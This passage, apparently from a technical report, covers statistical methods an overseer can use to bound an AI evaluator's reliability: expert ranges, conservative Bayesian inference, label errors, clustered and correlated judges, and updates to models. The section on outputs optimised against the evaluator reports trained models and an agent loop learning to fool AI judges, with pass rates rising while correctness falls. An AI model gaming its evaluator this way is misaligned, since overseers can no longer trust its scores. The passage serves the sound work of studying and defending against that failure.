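The questions put to experts can be informal. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate for each price change. The facilitator told them that the analysis would treat the two bounds as a 90% interval and the best estimate as a median. The facilitator based the calibration questions on past changes in food prices. For an AI evaluator, the calibration questions could be about earlier evaluators with long records, such as how many of 200 known flaws one of them had flagged.

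### How often the intervals contain the truth

Experts' intervals are usually too narrow. Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies, all with known true values. They describe overconfidence as "not rare" and underconfidence as rare. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in an earlier set of 33 applications of the classical method.

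That result is poor, even though the test is lenient. An expert whose 90% intervals really do contain the truth 90% of the time will miss three or more questions out of ten 7% of the time, and four or more about 1% of the time. If we doubt an expert only after four misses, one whose "90%" intervals contain the truth just 70% of the time will still pass the test 65% of the time.

Like narrow intervals, medians that are all too high or too low reduce scores, as in the example above. The choice of calibration questions can reduce them too. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes that the test assumes independent questions, whereas analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One unexpected event can then put many correct answers in the same interval and make every expert look bad. In Calleo's simulations,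 a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

An overseer could easily run into this problem by asking an expert ten questions about judges built on the same language model. An expert who misjudges that model will miss most of them, so the ten questions are closer to one question than to ten independent ones.

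A fixed correction, such as doubling every range, would therefore be rash. But underconfidence is rare, so an overseer with no calibration data has good reason to assume that a stated 90% interval has less than a 90% chance of containing the true value.

### Three ways to combine ranges

Suppose three experts give ranges of 0.70 to 0.90, 0.80 to 0.95 and 0.50 to 0.75 for the evaluator's accuracy. The overseer could take the hull (the shortest interval that contains all three ranges), their intersection, or an interval whose ends are the averages of their lower and upper ends.

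| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.50 to 0.95 | At least one expert's range contains the true accuracy |
| Intersection | Empty | Every expert's range contains it |
| Average of the ends | 0.67 to 0.87 | The experts' errors roughly cancel out |

The intersection is empty because the second expert's lowest value, 0.80, is above the third expert's highest, 0.75. It is useful to know that at least one of them must be wrong, but the rule doesn't identify which. Relying on the intersection is risky even when it isn't empty. If each range has a 50% chance of containing the truth, independently of the others, the intersection of all three will contain it only one time in eight.

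With the same 50% ranges, the hull would contain the truth at least seven times in eight if the experts' errors were independent, but experts who have read the same papers tend to be wrong together. The hull also extends as far as the most extreme expert's range, and consulting another expert can widen it but never narrow it. A compromise is to keep every accuracy that at least two experts consider possible. Here that leaves two separate ranges, 0.70 to 0.75 and 0.80 to 0.90.

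Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging experts' ranges "a very common and rather severe mistake" when the ranges are quantiles. In their example, one expert has a 90% interval from 0 to 1 and another has one from 10 to 11. The average runs from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be, and it is as narrow as either original interval, so it doesn't reflect the experts' disagreement.

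They recommend averaging the experts' probabilities instead. We can do this by treating each of the three ranges as a 90% interval, spreading the 90% evenly within it and the remaining 10% over nearby accuracies, as the classical method does. With equal weights, the combined distribution has a 90% interval of about 0.52 to 0.94, which is nearly the same as the hull of the three ranges.

Averaging the ends is sound in one case, when each range gives an expert's lower and upper probability that the next verdict is right. The averaged range then contains exactly the probabilities that come from taking one distribution from each of the three experts and mixing them equally. The overseer therefore has to know whether the experts were describing an unknown accuracy or the next verdict, which people rarely distinguish when they answer informally.

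Equal weights ignore demonstrated differences between experts, but they are good enough for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid excluding the truth, and they need no calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues compared them with the classical method's performance weights in the same 49 studies, setting the performance weights on 80% of the calibration questions and testing on the rest. Performance weights got a better combined score in 42 studies, but most of the gain came from narrower distributions. Mean statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5.

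### Conservative Bayesian inference

Salako and Muhammad assess safety-critical software with conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the worst case over all priors that fit the assessor's statements. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, and a single partial statement is enough to apply it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) mentions that Salako has also applied it to binary classifiers. An evaluator with two verdicts is a binary classifier.

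Suppose an expert is 60% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.05, and the evaluator then catches 30 out of 30 flawed outputs. How sure can the overseer be that the miss rate is at most 0.10?

If the miss rate is m, the probability of catching all 30 is (1 − m)^30, which falls as m rises. Every admissible prior puts 60% of its probability somewhere between 0 and 0.05 and 40% somewhere above 0.05. To make the posterior probability of the claim as low as possible:

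- The 60% should go where it explains the record worst, which is at 0.05. The probability of the record there is 0.95^30, or 0.215.
- The 40% should all go above 0.10, because anything between 0.05 and 0.10 would support the claim. Above 0.10, it explains the record best just past the boundary, where the probability of the record is 0.90^30, or 0.042.

By Bayes' rule, the worst-case posterior probability is

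(0.6 × 0.215) / (0.6 × 0.215 + 0.4 × 0.042) = 0.88.

Raising this to 0.95 takes 47 catches without a miss (about 470 labelled outputs if one in ten is flawed), and raising it to 0.99 takes 78.

The result is very different for the claim that the miss rate is at most 0.05. The worst prior still puts its 60% at 0.05, but the 40% can now sit just above 0.05. Both parts explain the record equally well, so its probability cancels:

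0.6 × 0.95^n / (0.6 × 0.95^n + 0.4 × 0.95^n) = 0.60.

The overseer's worst-case probability that the miss rate is at most 0.05 stays at 0.60 after 30 catches or 30,000. A clean record can strengthen a claim only if there is a gap between the claim and the expert's statement, or if the expert says more. Suppose the expert also gives a 40% chance that the miss rate is at most 0.01. Thirty catches in a row are much more likely at a miss rate that low than at one near 0.05, so the worst-case probability rises to 0.80.

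After a single miss, the worst-case probability of either claim drops to zero. As with the coarse accuracy intervals considered earlier, the optimistic share of the prior could all be on a miss rate of zero, which the miss rules out. Hardly anyone believes that an AI evaluator never misses, and an expert can fix the problem by setting a lower bound on the miss rate. If the expert is certain that the miss rate is at least 0.01, then after 29 catches and one miss, the worst-case probability that the miss rate is at most 0.10 is 0.70. On the running record of four catches and one miss, that probability is only 0.15. The record is too short to support much optimism, and one miss in five fits a miss rate of 0.20 far better than one of 0.01.

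Quantiles are partial statements too. For the expert who gave 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 for the overall accuracy, the probability that the accuracy is at least 0.8 was exactly 0.50 at first. After 18 right verdicts out of 20, it is between 0.49 and 0.92. The lower end hasn't risen because the claim's threshold is the expert's own median, so the problem is the same as with the miss rate of 0.05.

#### What 88% means

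A frequentist would report a higher figure from the same 30 catches without asking any expert. An evaluator with a miss rate of 0.10 would catch all 30 only 4.2% of the time, so the record gives slightly more than 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.10. Like any confidence level, that figure describes the procedure, whereas 0.88 is a probability for the claim itself, given the expert's opinion. Someone with no opinion would get a worst-case probability of zero for the claim.

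The reliability of the result therefore depends on the expert's 60%. If three experts gave 80%, 60% and 30% for the same statement, the worst-case probabilities after 30 catches would be 0.95, 0.88 and 0.68. An overseer who used the hull of the three experts' views would have to report 0.68, the lowest of the three.

The 0.88 also depends on the 30 catches being independent. Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. At its most extreme, the evaluator catches either everything or nothing in a given test, so an evaluator with a miss rate of 0.10 catches all 30 flawed outputs 90% of the time. Suppose the overseer gives this kind of dependence a probability of just 5%, taken from the expert's 40%. In the worst case, the miss rate under dependence is just above 0.10, and the 0.88 falls to 0.68. After 100 catches it is only 0.07, because 100 catches in a row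 are much more likely under this dependence than with independent catches and a miss rate of 0.05.

This seems too pessimistic when the flawed outputs are of many different kinds, but it is a fair warning if an overseer has planted 100 variants of one bug. Salako and Zhao's analysis of a nuclear plant's protection system also suggests that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

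### When the experts and the record disagree

Conservative Bayesian inference makes no assumption about the shape of the prior. A simpler approach uses beta priors, as the imprecise Dirichlet model does, but lets the experts narrow the range of t, the share of imaginary verdicts that were right. The strength is the number of imaginary verdicts that their answers count as.

Suppose the experts agree that the accuracy is between 0.90 and 0.95, and the overseer gives this opinion a strength of 10. Only 2 of the first 10 checked verdicts turn out to be right. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.90 would do that badly less than once in a million tests. Adding the real verdicts to the imaginary ones gives

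lower bound = (9 + 2)/20 = 0.55, upper bound = (9.5 + 2)/20 = 0.575.

The test narrows the interval from 0.05 to 0.025, so the overseer appears to know more than before, even though the result was very surprising. Neither the experts nor the record supports the new interval, since the experts expected a reliability of at least 0.90 and the record shows 0.20.

Walter and Coolen (2016) explain why in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*. With a fixed strength, the new width is the old width multiplied by strength/(strength + n), whatever the verdicts were, so ten right verdicts would have narrowed the interval by just as much. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) shows the same effect for component lifetimes, where early failures shift the set of estimates but leave it about as precise as before.

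The remedy, which Walter and Augustin proposed in 2009, is to give the strength a range as well. If the opinion is worth anything from 1 to 10 imaginary verdicts, the most pessimistic member of the set has an accuracy of 0.90 and a strength of 1, so the record easily outweighs it. The most optimistic has 0.95 and a strength of 10:

lower bound = (0.9 + 2)/11 = 0.26, upper bound = (9.5 + 2)/20 = 0.575.

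The width is now 0.31, about six times what it was before the test. In Walter and Coolen's general formula, it is the sum of two parts. The first is 0.025, the width that a fixed strength of 10 gives. The second is the distance (0.70 here) from the observed frequency to the nearest end of the experts' range, multiplied by a factor that grows with the range of strengths. This second part is zero when the observed frequency falls inside the experts' range. With 9 right out of 10, for example, the bounds are 0.90 and 0.925, the same as with a fixed strength of 10.

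| Checked verdicts | Strength fixed at 10 | Strength from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 right | 0.90 to 0.925 | 0.90 to 0.925 |
| 2 of 10 right | 0.55 to 0.575 | 0.26 to 0.575 |
| 20 of 100 right | 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.27 |

The extra width disappears as the record grows, because 100 real verdicts outweigh ten imaginary ones. No record can conflict with the imprecise Dirichlet model in this way, because the model includes every t between 0 and 1.

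The hull of the three experts' ranges is 0.50 to 0.95. With strengths from 1 to 10, it gives next-verdict bounds of 0.77 and 0.92 for the running record, compared with 0.82 and 0.91 from the Dirichlet model with s = 2. The overseer is slightly less certain after asking the experts because their disagreement counts for up to ten verdicts. The lower bound is also below the 0.80 that the earlier policy requires.

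Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use widening probability intervals as an alarm. Their simulated underwater robot has to find and turn valves, and during its mission it updates the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The intervals for these probabilities often widen at first, while there are few observations, and then narrow. If several keep widening at once, something more basic is probably wrong, such as a faulty sensor reporting clear water when the water is muddy.

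An overseer can read the interval from 0.26 to 0.575 in the same way. Before asking whether the evaluator is that bad, it makes sense to check whether the trusted labels are right, whether the experts had a different task in mind, and whether someone swapped "flawed" and "sound" in the spreadsheet. A swap would make an evaluator that is right 90% of the time appear to be right 10% of the time, which is close to the rate in the record.

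## Records that are not a fair sample

All the constructions so far assume that the checked verdicts are independent, correctly labelled draws from the cases that matter. Real records often violate one of these assumptions. A longer record with the same fault gives a narrower set that can be just as wrong.

### Wrong labels

Trusted labels are sometimes wrong too, so the overseer measures how often the evaluator's verdicts agree with the labels, which isn't quite the evaluator's accuracy. If a label is wrong with probability q, the agreement rate and the accuracy differ by at most q.

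The proof is short. When a label is right, the verdict agrees with it exactly when the verdict is right, so the case counts the same way in both rates. The rates can therefore differ only on wrongly labelled cases, which have a total probability of q. At worst, every one of those cases counts toward one rate and not the other, so

agreement − q ≤ accuracy ≤ agreement + q.

If one of the 20 labels in the running record is wrong, the evaluator was right on 17 to 19 outputs, or 0.85 to 0.95 of them. For the long-run accuracy, the overseer subtracts q from the lower end of the parameter region and adds it to the upper end. With q = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.68 to 0.99 becomes 0.63 to 1. After 180 right out of 200, the interval is 0.80 to 0.99 instead of 0.85 to 0.94, and label errors account for just over half of its width.

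The evaluator's true accuracy falls higher or lower in this range depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. If their mistakes are independent, accuracy is (agreement − q)/(1 − 2q), where q is the labeller's error rate, so an agreement of 0.90 and q = 0.05 give an accuracy of 0.94. With the same figures, accuracy is 0.85 if the evaluator repeats all the labeller's mistakes.

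Shared mistakes are a serious risk when the "trusted" label comes from another AI model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies as judges of which of two responses is better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges with 92% accuracy and this correlation would agree on 93.5% of cases and both be wrong on 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. If an overseer used one to label cases for the other and then applied the correction for independent mistakes, the second judge's estimated accuracy would be 102%, which is impossible.

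A wrong label changes sensitivity more than accuracy because the record contains so few flawed outputs. If the one missed flaw was really a sound output, the evaluator caught four out of four. If one of the 14 passed outputs labelled sound was really flawed, it caught four out of six. One wrong label can therefore put the observed sensitivity anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

To estimate q, the overseer can have a second person label some of the outputs independently. With only two possible labels, one person is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. It is higher if they both mislabel some of the same outputs, because this check misses those mistakes.

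Some of a good evaluator's apparent errors will be errors in the labels. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, examined 300 answers to school maths problems that AI judges had accepted and an automatic answer checker had marked wrong. The checker had misread 17 of them, and 12 of those came from one pairing with the strongest judge. If the overseer rechecks only the labels that contradict the evaluator, the measured accuracy can rise but not fall, so the overseer should also recheck a sample of the labels that agree with it.

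### When no amount of data moves the bounds

The imprecise Dirichlet model reacts much more violently to wrong labels. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, add a second step to the model, in which the checking process records each true outcome correctly or incorrectly with known probabilities. For a record of right and wrong verdicts, their main theorem gives these conditions:

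- The lower probability that the next verdict is right rises above 0 only if the record contains a verdict marked right, and the checking process can never mark a wrong verdict as right.
- The upper probability falls below 1 only if the record contains a verdict marked wrong, and the checking process can never mark a right verdict as wrong.

If both kinds of mistake are possible, even if they are rare, the bounds on reliability stay at 0 and 1 no matter how many checks are made. The same happens if the overseer is unsure of the error rate and describes it with any continuous distribution.

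The most extreme members of the set cause this. A member with t close to 0 puts almost all its probability on the evaluator always being wrong, which would make each of the 18 verdicts marked right a labelling mistake. A single right verdict would rule that out if the labels were perfect, but no record can rule it out completely when the labels are imperfect. At q = 0.05, an evaluator that is always wrong would produce 18 or more apparent successes in 20 less than once in 10^21 tests. However small that chance is, the set contains a member that gave the evaluator an even smaller chance of ever being right before the test.

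For the running record, with s = 2 and independent label errors at a rate of 0.05, the member with t equal to one in a million still gives a probability of about 0.83 that the next verdict is right. That probability collapses only when t is around 10^−19 or smaller. Piatti and colleagues' example, with 12 outcomes of one kind, 23 of the other and an error rate of 0.2, behaves similarly. A graph of the first kind's probability against t seems to end at about 0.34 as t approaches 1, and the jump to 1 is visible only when the part above t = 0.99999 is enlarged.

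The upper bound of 1 is easier to accept, because if one label in twenty is wrong, a perfect evaluator has a 26% chance of appearing to make at least two mistakes in 20 checks.

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, extended the result to every set of priors that starts with bounds of 0 and 1. If every possible reliability gives the record a positive probability, the bounds never move. They also examined three ways around the problem:

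1. Apply the model to the recorded outcomes, with priors that allow for the label errors. The bounds still don't move.
2. Apply the ordinary model to the recorded outcomes, then correct the answer for label errors. This can give impossible probabilities. For 20 right out of 20 and q = 0.05, the upper probability would be 1.06.
3. Ignore the label errors. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify but acknowledge that it has given useful results in practice, and they leave the contradiction open.

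They suggest excluding the most extreme priors, which makes learning possible, but note that the cut-off would be arbitrary. That objection seems weak for an AI evaluator. Nobody who checks one expects beforehand that it will be right less than once in a million cases, and excluding such values of t gives bounds of about 0.83 and 1. Any cut-off from 10^−4 to 10^−15 would give nearly the same answer.

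The other methods avoid this problem. With the same label errors and a threshold of 0.147, the likelihood-ratio region runs from 0.75 to 1, because it excludes the always-wrong evaluator, which explains the record very poorly. A contaminated prior keeps most of its weight on an ordinary distribution, which can be updated on imperfect labels without difficulty.

An overseer can also remove one kind of label error by planting flaws. A planted flaw is certainly there, so a flag on that output is right. But the evaluator may not handle natural flaws as well as planted ones, so a record built from planted flaws may not be a fair sample.

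### Cases that nobody can check

Suppose an overseer can check only 70% of cases, perhaps because nobody available has the expertise to check the rest, and the evaluator is right on 90% of the cases that can be checked. These cases contribute 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to its overall accuracy. The other cases add nothing if the evaluator is always wrong on them and 0.3 if it is always right, so its overall accuracy is between 0.63 and 0.93.

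The economist Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds for problems like surveys in which some people don't answer. Here they match the contamination formula with ε = 0.3. Applying the formula to both ends of the running record's Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range of 0.48 to 0.99. After 180 right out of 200, the range is 0.60 to 0.96. Further checks can narrow it from a width of 0.36 toward 0.30, but no lower.

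An assumption about the uncheckable cases narrows the range:

| Assumption about the uncheckable 30% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| The evaluator does no better on them than on the rest | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| It is right on at least half of them | 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Its accuracy on them is within 0.1 of its accuracy on the rest | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| It does equally well on them | 0.90 |

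The assumption in the second row is often reasonable, because cases that people can't check tend to be hard. But it lowers only the upper end, and an overseer usually cares more about the lower end. The third row's assumption, that the evaluator at least matches a coin flip, can be false even though it looks modest. An evaluator that passes every difficult output will be right on fewer than half of them if most are flawed. An overseer who reports 0.90 as the evaluator's accuracy is making the assumption in the last row, usually without noticing.

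Labels on the checkable cases can make some of these assumptions less credible, but they can't refute any of them. If the evaluator did worse on the cases that took longer to label, it probably does worse still on those nobody could label. The overseer can also compare how often the evaluator flags outputs in the checkable and uncheckable cases, which requires no labels. A large difference in flag rates shows that the two groups differ, but not whether the evaluator or the outputs are responsible.

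A direct test requires labels for some of the cases that seemed uncheckable. An outside specialist might label ten of them, chosen at random. If the evaluator is right on seven, the Clopper–Pearson interval for that group is 0.35 to 0.93, and the overall range narrows to 0.73 to 0.91, ignoring sampling error in the other group. Those ten labels raise the lower end by 0.10, which no number of extra checks on the easy cases could do.

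Sometimes the evaluator's verdicts determine which cases get checked. Commonly, reviewers look only at flagged outputs. In the running record, they would have found four real flaws and one false alarm, but would not know how many of the 15 outputs that passed were flawed. The evaluator's observed sensitivity could be anything from 0.21, if all 15 were flawed and it caught 4 out of 19, to 1, if all 15 were sound. An overseer who needs to know the miss rate has to label some outputs that the evaluator passed.

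### Clustered cases

Checked verdicts often come in groups, such as verdicts on five answers to the same question or on five patches for the same bug. Suppose an evaluator has an accuracy of 0.9, and the correlation between the correctness of two verdicts in the same group is 0.5. If one verdict is wrong, the probability that another in its group is wrong rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

With independent verdicts, the variance of the observed accuracy is θ(1 − θ)/n. With groups, each verdict also varies together with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The record is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent verdicts, its effective sample size:

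n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the 20 verdicts in the running record came in four groups of five, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 within each group, they would count as only 20/3, or about 7, independent verdicts. Scaling down the right and wrong verdicts in the same proportion widens the next-verdict bounds at s = 2 from 0.82–0.91 to 0.69–0.92. The likelihood-ratio region at the same threshold widens from 0.72–0.98 to 0.55–1.00.

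The record provides little information about ρ. If both wrong verdicts fell in the same group, a standard estimate of ρ would be 0.25, and if they fell in different groups, it would be slightly below zero. But two wrong verdicts would land in the same group by chance 21% of the time. The cautious choice is ρ = 1, which counts each group as a single verdict, so the record counts as four verdicts. Labeling new groups is also more useful than adding to old ones, because with ρ = 0.5, four groups can never count as more than eight verdicts, however large they are.

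*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that clustering can make a perfect record less reassuring than one with a mistake in it. In the earlier example, the expert's opinion was combined with a 5% chance that the evaluator catches either everything or nothing, and 100 catches in a row left a worst-case probability of only 0.07 that the miss rate was at most 0.10. If the evaluator had instead caught 99 and missed one, the record would rule out all-or-nothing behaviour. The worst-case probability would then be 0.99, provided the expert also rules out a miss rate below 0.01. Real clustering is rarely so extreme, and a weaker form would still be consistent with a single isolated miss, so the effect would usually be much smaller.

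### Judges that share their mistakes

The same formula applies to a panel of AI judges that vote on one output, with the panel as the group. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each pair. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes counted as about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no panel, however large, could count as more than 2.6 independent votes.

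Kohli's nine judges, with individual accuracy of about 68%, were unanimously wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. When Kohli's panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges were independent. Some of the items are ambiguous, which could lead the judges to err on the same items, but differences in difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the nine judges counted as 2.0 independent judges.

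Hossain and colleagues built ten judges from five small open models, with two prompts each, and found a correlation of 0.21 between their errors. This made the ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4. Choosing leading models from different companies did not visibly reduce the correlation, which was about the same among three models from Google.

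Effective size measures how much independent evidence the votes provide, not how often the panel is right. On the 400 pairs Hossain and colleagues used for this comparison, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, while the majority vote of the ten small judges was right 60% of the time (counting ties as errors). Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective size, to 3.8, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

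Treating every vote as a separate observation overstates how much evidence a record contains. Ten judges who each assess the same 20 outputs give 200 votes, but if votes on the same output have a correlation of 0.21, they are equivalent to about 70 independent votes for estimating the judges' average accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better when each vote counted separately, but not when each pair of responses counted once.

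A short record can't show in any detail which judges fail together. Seven judges who each pass or flag an output can produce 128 different patterns of votes, and most of these won't appear in 20 checks. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared a table of all such patterns with simpler ways of combining the votes, which had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that keeping weak judges and correcting for their biases usually gives better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate judges. But Li had at least 175 labelled pairs for the correction, far more than the running record contains.

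### Outputs optimised against the evaluator

Once a system's outputs depend on the evaluator's verdicts, the evaluator's sensitivity can fall even if the evaluator stays the same. The previous faults don't require anyone to react to the verdicts.

Resubmission alone can cause this. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.80 passes one flawed output in five. If a system can submit variants of a flawed output until one passes, and the verdicts are independent, one gets through within three attempts 49% of the time and within ten attempts 89% of the time. The evaluator still flags 80% of the flawed variants it checks, but the overseer receives only those that passed.

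Training goes further, because the system learns what kinds of flaws the evaluator misses. Wang trained two small language models on school maths problems, rewarding them according to the verdict of an AI judge that saw each solution but not the reference answer. Each judge started with a cut-off that accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows the share of wrong solutions each judge flagged at the start and after 100 to 150 training steps.

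| Judge | Trained model (parameters) | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Steps until 30% of it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.53 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.46 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.24 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.14 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.55 | 0.01 | 14 |

The Qwen2.5-3B judge had lost 30% of its sensitivity after about 1,100 solutions, at 64 solutions per step. A typical solution that the strongest judge wrongly accepted was fluent and correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

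The trained models didn't become detectably better at maths. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller model's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead, as a control, the larger model improved by about 5 percentage points, so the judge's reward explains that model's lack of progress. The smaller model didn't clearly improve under either reward.

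*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% during training while the true accuracy of the answers stayed near 20%. When training rewarded exact answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. Across three model sizes, the judge that accepted the fewest wrong answers before training (44%) accepted the most afterwards (93%). Wang found that more discriminating judges tended to lose less sensitivity, although the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges from three families still lost 37% to 85% of theirs. A good record from before training is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable.

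This can happen without retraining a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop that repeatedly changed an agent and kept the changes a judge scored highly. The score rose from 23% to 80% because the agent had learned to use phrases that the judge scored highly. Refining the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem, and tuning a judge on ten cases mostly fitted it to those ten. Judges that reason before answering are also vulnerable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on their verdicts learned to produce outputs that misled both those judges and other strong ones.

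If the evaluator in the running example lost 37% of its sensitivity, as the strongest judge did with the smaller model, its sensitivity would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. If its specificity stayed the same, Youden's J would fall from 0.73 to 0.43. No one could detect this drop from the 20 old verdicts, and none of the four constructions would widen the set to allow for it. Wang also tried to predict such losses from measurements made before training, but a blind test on three new judges was inconclusive.

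The overseer therefore needs checked verdicts on outputs the system produced after the optimisation. A few can be enough to expose a large drop in the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the overseer collects ten wrong answers from the trained model and becomes suspicious if the judge flags six or fewer. A judge whose sensitivity had fallen from 0.84 to 0.53 would fail this test 77% of the time, while one still at 0.84 would fail only 6% of the time.

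## Records that age when the evaluator or the evaluated system is updated

Developers replace AI models every few months, so a track record may describe an evaluator or an evaluated system that is no longer in use. How much of the record still applies depends on what changed.

| What changed | Still sound | In doubt | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | The old outputs and their trusted labels | Every old verdict | Run the new version on the old outputs |
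| The evaluated system | The old verdicts, as evidence about the old system's outputs | Sensitivity and specificity on the new system's outputs | Label some of the new outputs |
| The stream of cases | The evaluator's rates on each familiar type of case | The mix of types, and any type the record lacks | Reweight the record by type and label the new types |

A record can age even if neither model changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge drift" in *PromptOps* for a fixed judge that loses agreement with human evaluators because the stream of cases has changed. In the simplest case, only the share of flawed outputs changes, say from a quarter of the stream to half. An evaluator with the running record's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.93 then drops from 0.90 accuracy to 0.87, although it handles each kind of output as before. An overseer who kept the two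 rates separate can calculate this drop without new labels. If the new flaws are also subtler than the old ones, sensitivity itself falls, and the overseer needs new labels to measure by how much.

Kleinkop and colleagues rewrite the judge's instructions when its errors build up. This restored performance after a simulated shift in customer-service chats, though the best method and timing varied between judges. But a judge with new instructions is a new evaluator, so rewriting them also makes the earlier track record outdated.

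### A new version of the evaluator

If newer AI judges were always stricter, an overseer could treat the old version's sensitivity as a minimum for the new one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested that assumption on three updates of openly available models. The judges scored 348 proposals for machine-learning research, taken from conference submissions whose reviewers had rated their soundness. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, a reference set that included clean and flawed examples, and the rest formed a pool. Zhang and Yang fixed the model weights, prompts and analysis for each stage before generating any of its scores.

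| Update | Shift in mean score on the pool (positive = stricter) | Separation of clean and flawed anchors | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond rescoring noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% | 14 points |

The shifts and separations are in standard deviations. Two of the three new versions were more lenient, and the Gemma shift on the pool could be due to chance.

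The last column accounts for the noise in these judges' scores, which also change when the same version scores the same proposal twice. Relative to that noise, the Gemma update changed the selection most, and Mistral's 59% falls to 14 points. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the 300 pool proposals the same score, so at least 69 of the 90 places in the top 30% went to proposals with tied scores.

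Apart from its scores on proposals, the new Mistral version looked normal. Its written comments were specific to each proposal, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and it still distinguished good work from bad in code reviews. A track record therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and task, and a good record on code would not have predicted the collapse on proposals.

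Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change by what an overseer can do about them:

- **All scores shift together.** The order of the proposals stays the same, so moving the cut-off repairs most of the damage. The Qwen update was mainly of this kind.
- **Proposals change places.** Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No formula can convert the old scores into the new, so the overseer has to rescore everything or keep the old version.
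- **The scores stop discriminating.** The overseer shouldn't use the new version for this task.

For an evaluator that flags every output below a cut-off, a lenient shift lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. A reordering can raise or lower either rate, and a collapse brings Youden's J close to zero.

Zhang and Yang report that about 200 calls on the anchors are enough to tell these cases apart. They chose the thresholds for this audit after seeing most of the data, so its performance on two later replacements is better evidence. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the audit correctly indicated that the cut-off should move, but it understated the change. The two versions placed 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the pool. DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than the smaller one it replaced, and the audit again indicated that the cut-off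 should move, but nobody checked that result on the pool.

### A new system to evaluate

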